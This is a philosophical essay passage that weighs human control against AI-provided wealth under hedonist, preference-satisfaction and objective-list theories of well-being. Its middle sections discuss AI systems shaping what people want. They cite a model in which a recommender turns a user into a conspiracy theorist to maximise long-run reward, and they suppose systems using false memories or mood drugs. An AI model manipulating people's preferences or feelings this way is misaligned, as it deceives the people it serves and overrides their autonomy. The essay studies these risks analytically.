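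A study of mothers points the same way. Those who stayed at home but wanted to work adjusted worst, worse than those who worked for the money but would rather have stayed at home. The match between a mother's situation and her wishes mattered most. This is encouraging for World B if the AI systems give people lives they would have wanted anyway, and discouraging if they don't.

Lottery winners are unusually free to choose whether to work, and 85 to 89 percent of them keep working. The average prize in a Swedish study was just under $400,000, which few people could retire on. In an American study it was $7.2 million, and $5.2 million among the winners who kept working. Many winners used the money to take a few weeks' unpaid leave or cut their hours. This is good evidence that people value something in work besides the wage. It's weaker evidence about pleasure, since winners may keep working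 out of habit or because their friends are at work during the week.

The feeling of depending on someone else for an income also matters, because people in World B depend on AI systems for nearly everything. Married men who rely entirely on their partner's earnings report more psychological discomfort than men in couples who contribute about equally. That discomfort directly lowers a score based on pleasure, though part of it may come from the expectation that husbands should earn.

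Other findings about spouses are about danger more than discomfort. Women with their own income are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent. Nobody in World B suffers such a fall, because the provision never ends. But a hedonist deciding whether to risk building World B should consider these findings, since people who can't leave an arrangement have no protection if it turns bad.

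Some of these results also show that consumption is a poor measure of feelings. With γ = 2, halving someone's consumption cuts their score from 6 to 5, yet an unemployed person may lose much of their income and feel about the same from day to day. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A European study found a 23 percent drop in depression as people passed the early retirement age, with no significant rise in government payments. Apparently they felt better because nobody expected them to have a job any more.

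### From losing a job to losing control

That last finding is also a reason for caution in applying this research to a whole society. Unemployment hurts people partly because others still have work. A British study found that it does less psychological harm when a person's partner, other adults in the household or people of the same sex in the region are also unemployed. In World B everyone has lost control to the same degree, so nobody has reason to feel ashamed in front of others.

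Money also matters. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted well-being better than anything else, though status, daily structure and a sense of shared purpose also mattered. Factory closures increased depression nearly four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets and different attitudes to work. People in World B have ten times today's consumption, so they would escape the harm from financial strain.

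Other differences make World B look worse. An unemployed woman can still apply for jobs, move to another town or vote for a different government. She has lost one important part of her life, whereas people in World B have permanently lost the power to make any of the large decisions. We don't know whether a permanent loss would hurt more, because people have no hope of reversing it, or less, because they stop struggling against it.

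Job loss is also different from loss of control. Hana has worked for forty years and never decided where she worked. The studies of retirees and mothers are closer to her situation because they consider choice, but they mostly measure whether people chose one particular change. The first inhabitants of World B might have voted for it, and could resemble people who retired gladly. Their grandchildren would have had no say, and no study covers people who were born into a life without work.

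The Gulf states offer a partial comparison. Before oil prices fell in 2014, governments there gave large numbers of citizens secure, well-paid public jobs with light workloads. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private employees. So people can feel good in an economy where the state provides for them. But this compares two groups of workers under the same kinds of government, so it can't show how more political control would affect either group's happiness.

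Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from modern societies with strong expectations about work, and that future societies may be very different. They also selected and interpreted the studies themselves, which leaves more room for judgement than a systematic review would. They conclude that policies to replace people's income are not enough unless people's ability to choose is also protected. A hedonist can accept this as advice for the coming decades, because losing choice often makes people miserable. In World B, people are comfortable, everyone is in the same position and good decisions are made for them, so a hedonist should probably still rank it slightly above World A, though without much confidence.

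### Contentment by other means

The hedonist's ranking depends on people in World B feeling good, but not on why they do. Suppose Hana's one sadness is that she never chose her career. AI systems could make her happier by giving her a false memory of choosing it. They could also put a drug in the water that made everyone slightly more cheerful. If there were no side effects, a hedonist would have to score both changes as improvements for the people affected.

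Hedonists have good reasons to oppose such methods in real life. Drugs have side effects, and people who discover a lie are often furious. A government allowed to manage its citizens' moods would probably use that power to stay in office. But these reasons all concern what might go wrong, so they no longer apply if the AI systems make no mistakes and nobody ever finds out. A hedonist could still say that drugging people without their consent is morally wrong, but not that it makes their lives go worse.

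This is a serious fault in a method for judging a world run by AI systems, because they might be much better at changing feelings than anyone is today. The better they became at it, the less we could infer from a high score about the rest of people's lives.

A woman in World B might be angry every morning because she can't move to the coast. The systems could let her move, or they could give her a tablet that takes the anger away. If she would feel equally good either way, a hedonist would score the two outcomes the same, and the tablet is cheaper. But with the tablet she still lives inland and may still want to move.

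## Scoring by satisfied preferences

On preference-satisfaction theory, a tablet that takes away the woman's anger leaves her wish to live by the sea unsatisfied, so letting her move is better. But if a stronger tablet also took away her wish to move, she would have one fewer frustrated preference, and it isn't obvious on what grounds a preference theorist could object.

### Frustrated wants that nobody feels

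The theory seems to have an easy answer to the experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as one reason for adopting it. Polly presumably wanted real friends and had none, so her life went worse than Molly's, although she never found out. A preference theorist can say this without claiming that truth is good for everyone. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), most desire theorists give more weight to stronger desires, so how much worse Polly's life went depends on how much she wanted real friends.

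The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose Hana wanted to choose her own career, but AI systems chose it for her. She has a frustrated want that Ruth doesn't have, and by her own standard her life went worse in that respect. If most people in World B want to run their own lives, most of them have a frustrated want like Hana's. A consumption-based score doesn't count these wants, because nobody there can buy control.

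World B could still score higher, because people also want what money buys and World B gives them five times as much to spend. Someone who would rather be rich than choose her own town is better off in World B by her own standard, and many people on low incomes may feel that way. The comparison depends on how strongly people want each thing, which nobody has measured for these two worlds.

The result also depends on how we add desires together. Suppose Hana's desire to choose her work is twenty times as strong as an ordinary desire for a good dinner, and the extra wealth in World B satisfies one more ordinary desire every day. If the career desire counts once, three weeks in World B make up for it. If it counts again on every day she holds it, the extra dinners never outweigh it. Heathwood reports that desire theorists disagree about whether duration matters. Some avoid adding desires together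 by asking which whole life a person most wants to lead, which may well be one with fewer satisfied desires.

### Wants about how society is run

Collective control raises a further problem, because many wants seem too remote from a person's life for their satisfaction to improve it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that everyone believes to be fatal, hoping he would recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, it seems odd to say that this makes Parfit's own life better. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* agrees with Shelly Kagan that someone who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime gains nothing if it is.

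If such wants don't count, the nurse's wish for her country to govern itself may not count either. Mark Overvold proposed counting only wants that can't be satisfied unless the person exists. This rule excludes the nurse's wish, since her country can govern itself without her, but it includes her wish to take part in governing. Heathwood thinks the rule excludes too much. Some football supporters care about their team as intensely as about anything in their own lives, and it seems wrong to say that a win doesn't benefit them.

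Another solution is to count a want only if the person learns what happened. Parfit would then benefit if he heard that the stranger had recovered. The nurse's wish would count again, since everyone in World B knows who runs the country. But this rule weakens the answer to the experience machine, because a loss that Polly never discovers could no longer harm her. So preference theorists have a stronger case about control than about truth. Any of these rules would let them count Hana's wish to choose her career, because it is about her own life and she knows it went unmet.

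### People who do not want control

This answer doesn't cover people who would gladly plug in, so Bramble thinks the machine is a problem for preference-satisfaction theories too. If such people don't want real friends or real achievements, these theories imply that plugging in would be best for them. Bramble thinks they still seem to be making a mistake, and not merely about their own preferences.

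Part of this reaction is compatible with the theory. A man who wants bliss more than friendship, but still wants friends, misses something in the machine by his own standard, even if plugging in is best for him overall. Bramble's objection requires someone with no wish for friends at all, and that person is hard to imagine. Heathwood argues that if we do imagine her, it is at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit her as that it would. This argument draws on Peter Railton's principle that nothing can be good for a person unless she would find it attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware.

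The parallel case is World B a century later, when nobody wants to make the large decisions any more. People have about as much interest in choosing an occupation as in choosing which pipes run under their street. They still want what money buys, so on preference-satisfaction theory World B is better for them than World A.

Bramble's reaction is weaker here than in the tank case, because people in World B keep their real friends and work. In many societies parents have chosen their children's trades, and a blacksmith's son who was happy to become a blacksmith doesn't seem to have made an obvious mistake. If the contented people of World B still trouble us, it may be because of how they became content.

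### Wants that shrink to fit

Adaptive preferences are wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes an unconscious process in which people alter their preferences in light of their options. The usual illustration is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Heathwood concedes that adaptive preferences are awkward for desire theories, because a man who has fully adapted is getting everything he wants, yet his situation seems unfortunate.

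Some adaptation is harmless. A runner with ruined knees may come to love swimming, and nobody thinks swimming does her less good because she would once have preferred to run. Other people deliberately train themselves to want less, as some Buddhists do, but they at least know what they have given up. That is why it matters that the process Colburn describes is unconscious.

The first inhabitants of World B might lose their wish for control in either way, but their grandchildren would never have had it. The grandchildren resemble the orphan monk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who began his training very young and has lived a sheltered life. When he gets the chance to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he stays, because he has no conception of what those lives are like. He has what he wants, though he might have been better off outside. His preference did not replace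 an earlier one, so we can't fault it by comparing it with what he used to want. A critic of World B has to appeal to what its people would have wanted in other circumstances.

### Systems that shape the wants they satisfy

AI systems could also change people's wants directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a small model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to explain why a system designed to satisfy preferences might do this. Engineers normally train a system to maximise a fixed reward function that represents what a person wants. In the model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The same action may then score well by a person's later preferences and badly by their earlier ones.

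Bob, for instance, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows him none, it scores zero. If it shows him one, it scores −100 by his present preferences, but he starts to believe conspiracy theories and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two rounds and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, and plans at least three rounds ahead, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

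Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change only once and cannot change back. If the best long-run average is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough planning horizon does best by changing the person's preferences.

It is harder to establish whether assistants already change people's values. *Who's in Charge?* used Anthropic's own models to rate 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One rating covered the potential for distorted value judgements, which arises when users let the assistant make moral judgements for them, so that its values may displace theirs. In severe cases, users did this systematically and made remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

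Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones in 1 in 210 and mild ones in 1 in 70, or about 2 percent of conversations in total. At the severe rate, an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would have roughly 48,000 severe cases daily. More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the ratings are approximate.

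These figures measure the opportunity for distortion. The researchers found no case in that week's conversations where a user's value judgements had demonstrably shifted, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed might not see any harm. The study also didn't follow users over time, so it can't show whether assistants change what people want.

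It does show that users usually start the process. In the moderate and severe cases, they nearly always asked for a moral verdict and seldom pushed back. They also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest this may reflect either a weakness in training assistants on short-term approval or "a robust human desire to defer". If people do want to defer, the preference-based case for World A is weaker even before anyone adapts.

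We have reason to doubt that they want it in the relevant sense. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. A man who asks an assistant whether to leave his girlfriend is pursuing an answer, but he may not like the idea of having someone else settle such questions, let alone of losing the power to settle them himself.

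### Whose preferences count

World B resembles Bob's case. Suppose the generation that lives through the handover loses one unit of preference satisfaction because it wants control, and each later generation gains one because it wants only the wealth. If the generations are equally large, the second generation's gain cancels the first's loss, and World B is ahead from the third onwards. The arrangement is permanent, so the planning horizon has no end. A preference theorist who adds up everyone's satisfaction as it occurs should then favour World B and anything that makes people stop wanting control sooner.

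We could avoid this by scoring by other preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and conclude that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies five of them to World B, assuming that the first generation wants control more than wealth and that later generations don't want control at all.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Better world | Main difficulty |
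|---|---|---|
| People before the handover | World A | Holds later people to wants they don't share |
| People at each moment | World B, given enough generations | Rewards systems for changing what people want |
| People at the end, looking back | World B | Ignores everyone who minded at the time |
| People as they would have become without AI influence | Unclear | Nobody can observe them |
| Everyone, each with a veto | Neither | Often blocks any change at all |

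Relying on earlier preferences can be harsh. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it. A population that insisted on governing itself and then found the work exhausting would be in a similar position.

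Counting earlier preferences also fits badly with the idea of well-being. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. His old wish seems to give him no reason to jump, unless he would later spend years regretting that he hadn't. If a person's past wants count for so little in her own life, her grandmother's wants can hardly decide how well it goes, though the grandmother's wish for control does matter to the grandmother's own score.

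The most natural option is to score each life by the wants the person has at the time, but it is also the one that rewards systems for changing what people want. This seems a more serious problem for preference theorists than Bramble's, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a strange case.

### Discounting some wants

A preference theorist can try to avoid the difficulty by not counting certain wants. The most popular proposal is to count what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, apart from facts about what is good. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. The monk would have to learn what a gardener's life is like. People in World B would have to learn what it is like to choose an occupation and live with the choice, and some of them might then want to choose.

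Giving people what they would want if they were informed might still do them little good. James Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he had trained his palate, but that he would not benefit from being served it now. Similarly, people who have never made large decisions might not welcome having to make them. A common response is to ask what a person's informed self would want for her as she actually is. But the informed self might despise her for her ignorance and not want what is good for her. If we stipulate that it wants only what is good for her, our definition of her good becomes circular.

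Information may also fail to resolve the disagreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that informed preferences deal with changes that come from learning. When people's values drift or transform, the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones. A grandmother and granddaughter could agree on every fact about both worlds and still want different lives. A theorist may predict that a fully informed granddaughter would want control, but he may be wrong. If he won't call her fully informed until she wants control, he is already treating autonomy as an objective good.

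A different proposal counts only preferences about one's life as a whole. It handles another of Parfit's cases, in which an addictive drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. The supply is free and never runs out. If every satisfied desire adds to well-being, the addict's life goes better, yet few people would agree to become addicted. AI systems could do something similar by prompting small wants all day and satisfying them immediately. This wouldn't raise the score if only whole-life preferences counted.

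In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant argues that this version is the same as the theory that well-being consists in a person's own judgement of how her life is going. Both let people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Plant thinks this leads to absurdity, because anyone could make her life go as well as possible just by deciding that it does. AI systems in World B could then give everyone maximum well-being by persuading them to rate their lives ten out of ten, and neither control nor wealth would make any difference.

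Plant invites sceptics to look for an objection that applies to only one of the two theories, and this may be one. A woman can decide to call her life a ten, but she can't stop wanting to live by the sea just by deciding to. The whole-life version may therefore escape this objection, but Plant also objects that dogs can't form a view of their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing could be good or bad for them. The whole-life version doesn't bring in autonomy as a hidden good, but it also doesn't rescue the case for World A, because a granddaughter in World B may reflect on her life as a whole and want exactly that life.

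The remaining proposal is to count only preferences that people form without manipulation. L. W. Sumner, whom Plant discusses, requires a person's endorsement of her life to be informed and autonomous, where "autonomous" means that she came to it in a normal way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible changes of preference from manipulation.

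It is hard to say which changes are permissible. Parents, schools and advertisers shape what people want in World A too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems will unavoidably shape people's wants as they become more capable and persistent. People born in World B have always been under that influence, so they have no earlier self we could ask. Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Sumner's requirement can't correct poor evaluative attitudes, because it concerns the social origins of a person's values. Even without manipulation, children in World B might place little value on control simply because they had never seen anyone exercise it.

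Some desire theorists would not discount manipulated wants. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends counting people's actual desires, including artificially aroused ones. When satisfying such a desire seems bad for someone, he would look for other desires that doing so frustrates. On this view, a want that AI systems planted counts like any other.

We can test whether the ban on manipulation relies on an objective good by imagining that the granddaughter learns exactly how AI systems shaped her wants. If she then changes her mind, the information requirement already covers her case. If she still wants the same life, a theorist who discounts her wants must think that making up her own mind is good for her whether or not she cares about it. That would make autonomy an objective good, and Richard Arneson openly accepts such goods.

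*Who's in Charge?* comes close to the same assumption. In its framework, people must discover their own values, so even a well-meaning assistant risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgements for theirs. Avoiding such substitution is a sensible rule for designing assistants, but a preference theorist needs a further argument to use that rule to measure well-being.

If autonomy is not an objective good, World B's score depends on what the people living there want. World A is better for people who want control more than the extra wealth, which may include most of those who grew up with control, while World B is better for descendants who don't want it. World B's score therefore rises as fewer people want control, even if nothing else in people's lives improves. Some preference theorists will accept this, since the alternative is to tell contented people that their lives are going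 worse than they think.

### Finding out what people want

Anyone using this theory to judge real steps towards World B would have to ask people what they want. The standard survey question asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. It is cheap and takes about thirty seconds, but it is a poor guide here because a woman who runs her own life and a woman who has given up hope of doing so might both answer eight.

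A better method would be to describe a life in World A and one in World B and ask people which they would rather lead. By varying the incomes, researchers could find the point at which each person switches, though turning that point into units of utility takes further steps. They should ask separately about reversible and permanent arrangements, since someone who likes taking advice may not want to be bound by it for life.

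The timing of the question matters too. According to Anthropic, users rated potentially disempowering conversations highly, but their approval fell below average when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. Users who had come to believe something false went on approving. So asking people straight after they hand over a decision may mostly measure their relief. Asking later would pick up some regrets, but would miss people who never realise that anything went wrong.

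A reversible trial would provide better evidence than either a forecast or a memory. Volunteers could let AI systems choose their jobs for two years and choose for themselves for another two, in random order, and say at each stage which arrangement they preferred. By the end they would have tried both, but volunteers probably like the idea more than most people do, and a temporary trial can't show how a permanent loss would feel.

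Researchers could also look for signs that people's preferences have adapted to their options. If the systems let people choose their dinner but not their town, and people still care about the first choice but stop wanting the second, their preferences have probably adapted. Another possible sign is people saying there is no point in wanting control, or wanting it for their children but not for themselves.

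A wish that returns as soon as the choice becomes available may also be a sign that the person had it all along. But a former smoker may crave a cigarette when offered one, and that doesn't prove he had wanted to smoke the whole time. The most convincing evidence of real indifference would come from people who had run their own lives for years and then handed over their decisions when they could have kept making them.

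In World B, nobody could collect that evidence. A trial would have to let people make their own decisions again, which the arrangement permanently rules out, and AI systems would decide who could run a survey and which questions to include. Researchers would have to collect the evidence before the handover, while people could still act on it.

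## Scoring by a list of goods

According to preference-satisfaction theory, a woman born in World B who has never wanted to choose her own work loses nothing when AI systems choose it for her. An objective-list theorist can hold that running one's own life is good for people whether or not they want to do it, and that she is therefore missing something, however content she feels.

The philosopher Richard Arneson moved from the first theory to the second. In 1989 he defined welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have after calm, fully informed deliberation. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes three problems that led him to abandon this definition. Injustice can damage people so deeply that they would endorse their narrow wants even if fully informed, and a preference theorist then has to say that they live well. People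 also make mistakes about their own good, though they may have every right to make them. And many wants, like the hope in Parfit's example that a sick stranger will recover, have little to do with the good of the person who has them. If each person decides which of her wants concern her own good, she must already have some idea of it that doesn't come from her wants.

The woman in World B resembles the damaged people, except that nobody has treated her cruelly. That makes her a harder case for the list theorist, because part of our reaction to damaged people is anger at whoever harmed them.

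### Who puts control on the list

Philosophers who accept objective-list theory disagree about what belongs on the list. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) gives the legal philosopher's seven basic goods as life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness, in Finnis's sense, is close to personal control. It means using one's own intelligence to decide how to act and live, with enough freedom to carry out the decision.

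Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, lists happiness, knowledge, accomplishment, personal relations "and so on". He presumably also includes autonomy, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his earlier work when it suggests that living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is itself a good.

Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, quotes a passage in which Derek Parfit, who gave objective list theory its name, mentions knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty. It is unclear from this list whether Parfit would include deciding how to live, because a person can also engage in rational activity by solving chess problems.

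In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defends pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy as elements of well-being. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) proposes six goods and leaves out autonomy and knowledge.

| Whose list | Autonomy or practical reason | Achievement | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Yes, as practical reasonableness | No | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, religion |
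| Griffin | Not by name in the short list | Yes, as accomplishment | Happiness, knowledge, personal relations |
| Parfit | Perhaps, as rational activity | No | Knowledge, love, awareness of beauty |
| Hooker | Yes | Yes, if significant | Pleasure, friendship, important knowledge |
| Fletcher | No | Yes | Friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |

Other writers mostly agree with Hooker. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, includes autonomy, and Heathwood includes freedom in a preliminary list. *William Frankena's list of terminal values*, a post on an AI alignment forum, reproduces a much longer list with separate entries for freedom, self-expression, and "power and experiences of achievement".

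These entries mainly concern personal control. Collective control would usually have to fall under another heading, perhaps as a joint achievement or a form of sociability. On a list theory, therefore, Hana, whose career AI systems chose, has a stronger complaint than the nurse who only loses her vote.

### How to test a candidate

Hooker counts a life as autonomous to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, chooses according to her own value judgements, and has thought about those judgements at least once. Jill lacks autonomy if Jack severely narrows her important options, or if he leaves them open but controls what she values. AI systems in World B narrow everyone's important options, even if they leave people's values alone.

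To test whether autonomy belongs on the list, Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more autonomy. If the extra autonomy doesn't make that life better for the person living it, autonomy comes off the list. If it does, the improvement may still come from some other good that increased along with it. Hooker thinks this needn't happen. People who decide for themselves have some successes, but they also ruin friendships and fail at projects, so we can imagine two lives that are equal in every other good, and he judges the more autonomous one better.

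Ruth and Hana are a pair of this kind, and there is no argument here to persuade people who feel no difference between their lives. Hooker reports a judgement and defends it against one rival explanation. Silverstein argues for another, that people have learned to value autonomy because it is useful. Fletcher warns that usefulness can distract us in such comparisons.

Fletcher has not tested whether autonomy belongs on his list, but his treatment of knowledge suggests how he might leave it off. He says that when knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit may come from achieving her goal of learning something, or from exercising an intellectual virtue. Listing knowledge as well would count the same benefit twice. Similarly, Ruth's choice of career may seem good for her only because finding her own way was an achievement, or because she respects herself for it.

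To check this, suppose Hana devised a new treatment for lame dogs that was as great an achievement as Ruth's finding her vocation, and that both women respect themselves equally. If Ruth's life still seems better, autonomy needs its own place on the list; otherwise, Fletcher's six goods may be enough. Ruth's life is much less obviously better once Hana has made her discovery, so achievement was probably part of why Ruth's life seemed better in the original comparison.

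Hooker also uses a sympathy test, similar to the earlier question of whether we pity Polly in her machine. He argues that because we feel sorry for people whose lives lack autonomy, we must believe that lacking it makes their lives worse. But he adds that we feel this way when other goods don't compensate them. People in World B do get some compensation, so they may have lost something even if we don't pity them.

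### The two worlds, good by good

The next table covers every good on Hooker's and Fletcher's lists. Each good has its own scale from 0 to 10, and the changes in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Good | What happens to it in World B | Change from World A |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Slightly more, mostly from extra leisure | +1 |
| Happiness | Slightly more, unless people resent their position | +1 |
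| Friendship | Friends are real and people have more time for them, but AI systems decide who lives near whom | 0 |
| Knowledge | Most of it survives, but people learn less about themselves | −1 |
| Achievement | People still do difficult things, within lives they did not plan | −2 |
| Self-respect | Uncertain | −1 |
| Virtue | People can be as kind and honest as before | 0 |
| Autonomy | Only the smaller choices remain | −6 |

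Knowledge loses a point because Hooker ranks knowledge of oneself above knowledge of general truths. Someone who has never had to choose between a career and a marriage may understand physics well but not know what she would give up for either. It is unclear whether self-respect would fall. People who think of themselves as wards may lose some, but nobody has singled them out, and they may be as proud of their gardens and their children as anyone in World A.

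Neither list includes consumption, so World B's wealth can raise its score only by adding to a listed good. In this example, it adds only to pleasure and happiness.

With equal weights, World B is 8 points behind on Hooker's list but only 1 point behind on Fletcher's. World B would tie on Hooker's list if pleasure counted nine times as much as each of the other goods, and on Fletcher's if pleasure and happiness each counted one and a half times as much as each of the others. With equal weights, it would also tie on Fletcher's list if its people kept all their self-respect.

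The objection to the consumption-based score therefore shows a partial loss. World B keeps most of the goods, and the size of the loss depends heavily on whether a list counts autonomy as a separate good and how much weight it gives it. None of these lists supports the claim that World B takes away everything worth having. Converting the points into units of flow utility is a separate step.

Equal weights are only a convenience. As Heathwood points out, a complete theory needs principles for comparing goods, and list theorists have supplied few. Fletcher leaves the relative importance of his six goods open, and mentions that some may be necessary for a good life, however much a person has of the others. If autonomy were one of these, nobody in World B would have a good life. That seems too strong, since it would also imply that the contented blacksmith's son doesn't have a good life.

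Hooker does offer one principle, that every good has diminishing returns. A friendless woman with many achievements would gain much more from one friendship than from another achievement. People in World B have plenty of pleasure and very little autonomy, so a little more autonomy would help them more than a little more pleasure. Adding up equal steps may therefore understate their loss. But they still choose their friends and how to spend their evenings. If those choices supply the first and most valuable portion of autonomy, their loss is smaller than six equal steps suggest.

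The kind of pleasure matters as well. Hooker imagines that Ajay, whose projects are going as well as before, discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed. The drink makes Ajay's life slightly better, but Hooker suggests that perhaps no amount of such passive pleasure is worth choosing over a significant amount of another good. If he is right, and most of what World B's extra wealth buys is like Ajay's drink, it could never make up for the lost autonomy. But the extra wealth could also pay for more active pleasures, such as cello lessons and long walks abroad.

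Finnis would object to adding up the goods at all. He thinks none of his seven goods outranks the others, and each person has to set her own priorities in light of her temperament and opportunities. A scholar may reasonably put knowledge first, and later give up her career to nurse a sick husband. In World B, AI systems would settle much of this for her, so she would lose both a good and the job of deciding how much the other goods should matter in her life.

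### Why these goods and not others

Critics of list theories find it suspicious that a philosopher can write down some attractive things and call the result a theory. Disagreements about what belongs on the list add to their suspicion. Hooker rejects the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life, at least as separate goods. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, a reply to him, uses his own tests to argue that both belong on the list. Hooker finds that we feel no sympathy for people who fail to live morally, whereas the reply describes such people as sad and pitiable. It agrees with him about autonomy.

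Fletcher answers by distinguishing between listing what is good and explaining why it is good. The Ten Commandments list some wrong acts, while the view that God's commands make acts wrong tries to explain why they are wrong. Objective-list theory is like the commandments, and he argues that hedonism is too, since it is a list with one entry. A hedonist thinks pleasure is good even for an ascetic who avoids it for fear of corrupting his soul. The hedonist can say little more about why pleasure is good than the list theorist can about why friendship is, and Fletcher writes that "all explanation stops somewhere."

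This is a fair reply to anyone who holds that only list theories lack foundations. It helps less with World B, where the dispute is over whether a particular good belongs on the list. If Fletcher leaves autonomy out and Hooker includes it, we need a reason to prefer one list, and the fact that hedonists also lack a deeper explanation doesn't give us that reason.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to provide one by saying what the goods have in common. He argues that each of them is desirable, and that something is desirable if it meets five conditions:

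- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to see that it benefits them.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Revenge fails the test because the satisfaction doesn't last. Reichlin thinks autonomy passes because most people want to make choices, and those who don't can often learn to value making them. He thinks its worth is clearest when people lose it, as when old people lose their independence or citizens lose their liberties. His other five goods are friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience and health.

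Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because it rarely satisfies people for long. Without pleasure, World B would lose one of its two gains in the table, but this makes the case against World B too easy. A life with Ajay's nightly drink seems a little better than the same life without it, even if the satisfaction doesn't last until morning.

World B also poses a problem for the five conditions themselves. If it lasts for a thousand years, most people who ever live there may not want autonomy, and nobody after the first generations will have had it to lose. Autonomy might then fail the first condition and be unable to meet the last. Reichlin can reply that wants reveal what is good rather than make it good, and that people in World B would come to value autonomy if they tried it. He may be right, but nobody has observed such people to test that prediction.

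### Goods that leave people cold

Another objection is that a list can count things as good for people who care nothing about them. Peter Railton called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage them. If we told the woman born in World B that she lacked autonomy, she might not care, and she would have some reason to think we were describing somebody else's good.

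Fletcher replies that every item on his list already involves caring. People can't be friends without affection or achieve something without aiming at it. Autonomy isn't on his list, but it would also involve caring. Arneson takes it to mean pursuing and achieving goals that a person has adopted for herself after reflection, and nobody is indifferent to such goals.

Reichlin finds this answer incomplete. A man can want his friend to be happy without ever having wanted a friendship. Likewise, the woman in World B could come to care about goals she had set herself and still not mind who sets them. Fletcher's reply does show that autonomy would engage her if she had it. That may be all the engagement we should require for a good she has never known.

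Arneson rejects the demand for engagement. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* recounts his example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she accepts a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem still makes her life better. In a second version, she loves someone who loves her back, but a Stoic philosophy has convinced her that attachments are bad for people, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of enjoyment elsewhere. It is hard to believe that the love does nothing for her. Arneson grants that she would benefit even more if she valued it, but concludes that no attitude towards a good is necessary for it to benefit someone.

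Samantha has love but denies its worth, whereas the woman in World B has little choice in her life and doesn't miss it. It is easier to see how love enriches Samantha's life than what the other woman's cheerful life lacks. Samantha's philosophy also rests on bad reasons, while the woman in World B may have no theory at all.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a middle position that fits her case better. On this view, a listed good counts for a person unless she would reject it after honest reflection, free of false beliefs and distorted wants. Indifference isn't rejection, so the woman who shrugs has still lost something. A neighbour who has thought hard about self-direction and concluded that it has no place in a good life may not have.

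The proposal rules out rejections that come from adaptive preferences, but people can accept that rule and still disagree about whose wants are distorted. A critic of World B will say that every rejection there comes from such preferences, while a defender will say that the neighbour has learned what matters in a secure and wealthy society.

### One good among several, or a condition for the others

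Some philosophers give a person's own attitudes a larger role by making other goods count only if the person has the right attitude toward them. Ronald Dworkin held that no part of a life makes it better unless the person endorses that part. On this view, if a misanthrope regards other people's love as worthless, their love doesn't make his life better. Will Kymlicka similarly thought that a life goes better only if the person leads it from the inside, according to her own beliefs about value.

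These conditions count against World B less than they seem to, because people can endorse a life they did not choose. Hana accepts the reasons for her posting and believes in her work, so her friendships and the patients she has cured count in full. The same work would count for nothing in the life of a colleague who thought it pointless.

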